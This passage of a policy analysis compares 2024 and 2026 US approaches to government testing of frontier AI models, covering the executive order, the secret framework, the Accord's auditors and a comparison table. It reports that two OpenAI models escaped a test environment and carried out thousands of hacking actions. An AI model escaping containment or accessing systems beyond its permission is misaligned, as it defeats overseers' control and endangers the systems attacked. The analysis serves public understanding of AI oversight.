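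The partners are meant to repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. Trump's order also told DHS to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Under Biden's memorandum, the government would find a danger and warn the developer, but nobody had the job of preparing the likely victims.

Trump also wrote that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. That wording limits only section 3, so it does not stop officials from using a different law. Ten days after the signing, Lutnick used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline.

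Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should continue to develop through democratic institutions, with advice from experts and the public. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order provided no new money and left unclear which organisations would do the technical work. It also warned that participating companies might face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

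### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not describe its contents. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the missing details included how the government would measure hacking ability and report the results.

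The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would get the details.

Most public knowledge of the framework therefore comes from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting on 4 August. They told Axios and Fortune that:

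- a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions;
- the government will keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who uses them;
- officials from several offices will carry out the review;
- "employees" will have limited access to a model during the 30 days.

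The last point is ambiguous. Nolan took it to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of a model while the government examined it. The word could also mean government employees.

The definition may cover more risks than the order's benchmark. A model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens could pose a "national security risk", but the order requires the agencies to build a benchmark only for cyber capabilities. Unless they have also built other tests, the broader wording may make little difference.

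The framework exempts open-weight models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said of the framework that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. He is right that a voluntary American process would not attract a Chinese developer that wants nothing from Washington. But the exemption also covers American open models, which would benefit most from review before release because nobody can recall them afterwards. Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal that officials told companies at the meeting that they might add open models later.

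### Secrecy and the framework's use so far

People from across the political spectrum asked for the framework to be published. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a public records request, arguing that a final agency decision is a clear example of a public record. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing.

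On 9 September a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release the White House AI framework, in a letter published by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

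A month after officials finished the framework, Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1. The company may have had reasons unrelated to the framework, but nobody outside the process can check.

Little is known about how officials have used the framework. The best-documented case of the government influencing a release came before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request, and shared the partners' names with officials. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Those events closely resemble the last two steps of the order, so the framework may have formalised what officials were already doing.

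The models VandeHei says the administration turned back may have gone through reviews under the framework, but he did not name them. There also appears to be no public list of the models the NSA director has found to be covered.

### The Accord and its auditors

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the Accord is voluntary but "morally binding", and that legislation could follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarized the terms as "police yourselves".

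The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton chairs. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

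The auditors are the Accord's only outside scrutiny. Unlike the testers in the memorandum, they are hired by the company, and their job is to "monitor model safety". An auditor could do that by checking whether the company follows its own procedures, without ever asking a model how to make a weapon. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The December dates don't include one for publishing their findings either.

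The controls address one danger that Executive Order 14409 neglects. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Two OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment did this when they carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the memorandum, the institute was to test for this kind of autonomous behaviour, whereas the Accord leaves it to the developers and the auditors they hire.

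Whether a company signed the Accord is a poor indicator of whether it has a testing agreement with the institute. Meta signed, although neither it nor the Commerce Department had announced such an agreement. Microsoft has one but was not among the six signatories.

### The two designs compared

The 2026 column covers Executive Order 14409 and what is known of the August framework.

| Feature | The memorandum, 2024 | The order and framework, 2026 |
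|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | The institute for most unclassified tests, the NSA for classified cyber tests and the Energy Department for nuclear tests | The NSA director decides which models are covered, and several offices review them |
| Risks covered | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological threats, and autonomy | Cyber, with undefined "national security risks" in the framework |
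| Models covered | Frontier models, open or closed | Closed models above a classified threshold |
| Secrecy | Classified and unclassified tests under published rules, with a classified annex | Classified benchmark and threshold, and an unpublished framework |
| Access period | Not fixed, though the Energy Department had 30 days for its first evaluations | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
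| Reporting | The institute's results to the developer and the national security adviser before release, and yearly reports to the president | Assessments to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Legal force | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies, with no authority for licensing |

The legal force is almost the same on paper, but the action against Anthropic has made refusal riskier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, used similar words and thought the new system might be "more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. These critics have a point, but the pressure on companies came mainly from Lutnick's export controls, which he could have imposed while the memorandum was in force.

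### Whether the change was justified

The administration had good reason to concentrate on hacking. By June 2026 it had seen what Mythos Preview could do, and the escaped agents in July made the danger harder to dismiss. The public evidence that models help people make biological or chemical weapons is less direct, because it comes mostly from tests of knowledge and laboratory skills. Specialists are scarce, so it makes sense to assign them to the most immediate danger.

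Assessing that danger requires classified knowledge, and the NSA has far more of it than the institute. The order also connects testing to defence by letting hospitals, banks and utilities use a dangerous model before criminals can.

But no presidential order now requires anyone to test for the other risks. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a beginner through making a biological virus might never reach the NSA's threshold. The institute or the Energy Department might still catch it. Both had asked for money to continue such tests in 2027, but they wrote those requests before the repeal, and officials can now drop the work without defying a presidential order.

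The public can also no longer see the results, mainly because of the separate order to stop publishing in June 2026 rather than the repeal. The new design also keeps the rules secret, so people outside the process cannot read the August framework and see which agency is late, as they could with the memorandum. An article carried by the AI Now Institute observed that, judging by the leaks, the framework seems to leave out many of the core concerns about AI safety.

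Secret rules also make favouritism possible. The Center for American Progress imagined a president naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democrats. That example is far-fetched, but one bank could more plausibly get a month to repair its systems while its rival does not. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge such decisions in court. Representative Trahan would go further and move the oversight to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

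The urgency of cyber risk justified a new process to address it, but did not require the White House to abandon the older tasks. Executive Order 14409 and the memorandum were both in force from 2 to 5 June 2026, and nothing in the order conflicted with testing models for biological, chemical or nuclear dangers. Trump could have kept section 3.3, or copied the parts he wanted into NSPM-11, and still had the NSA's secret benchmark.
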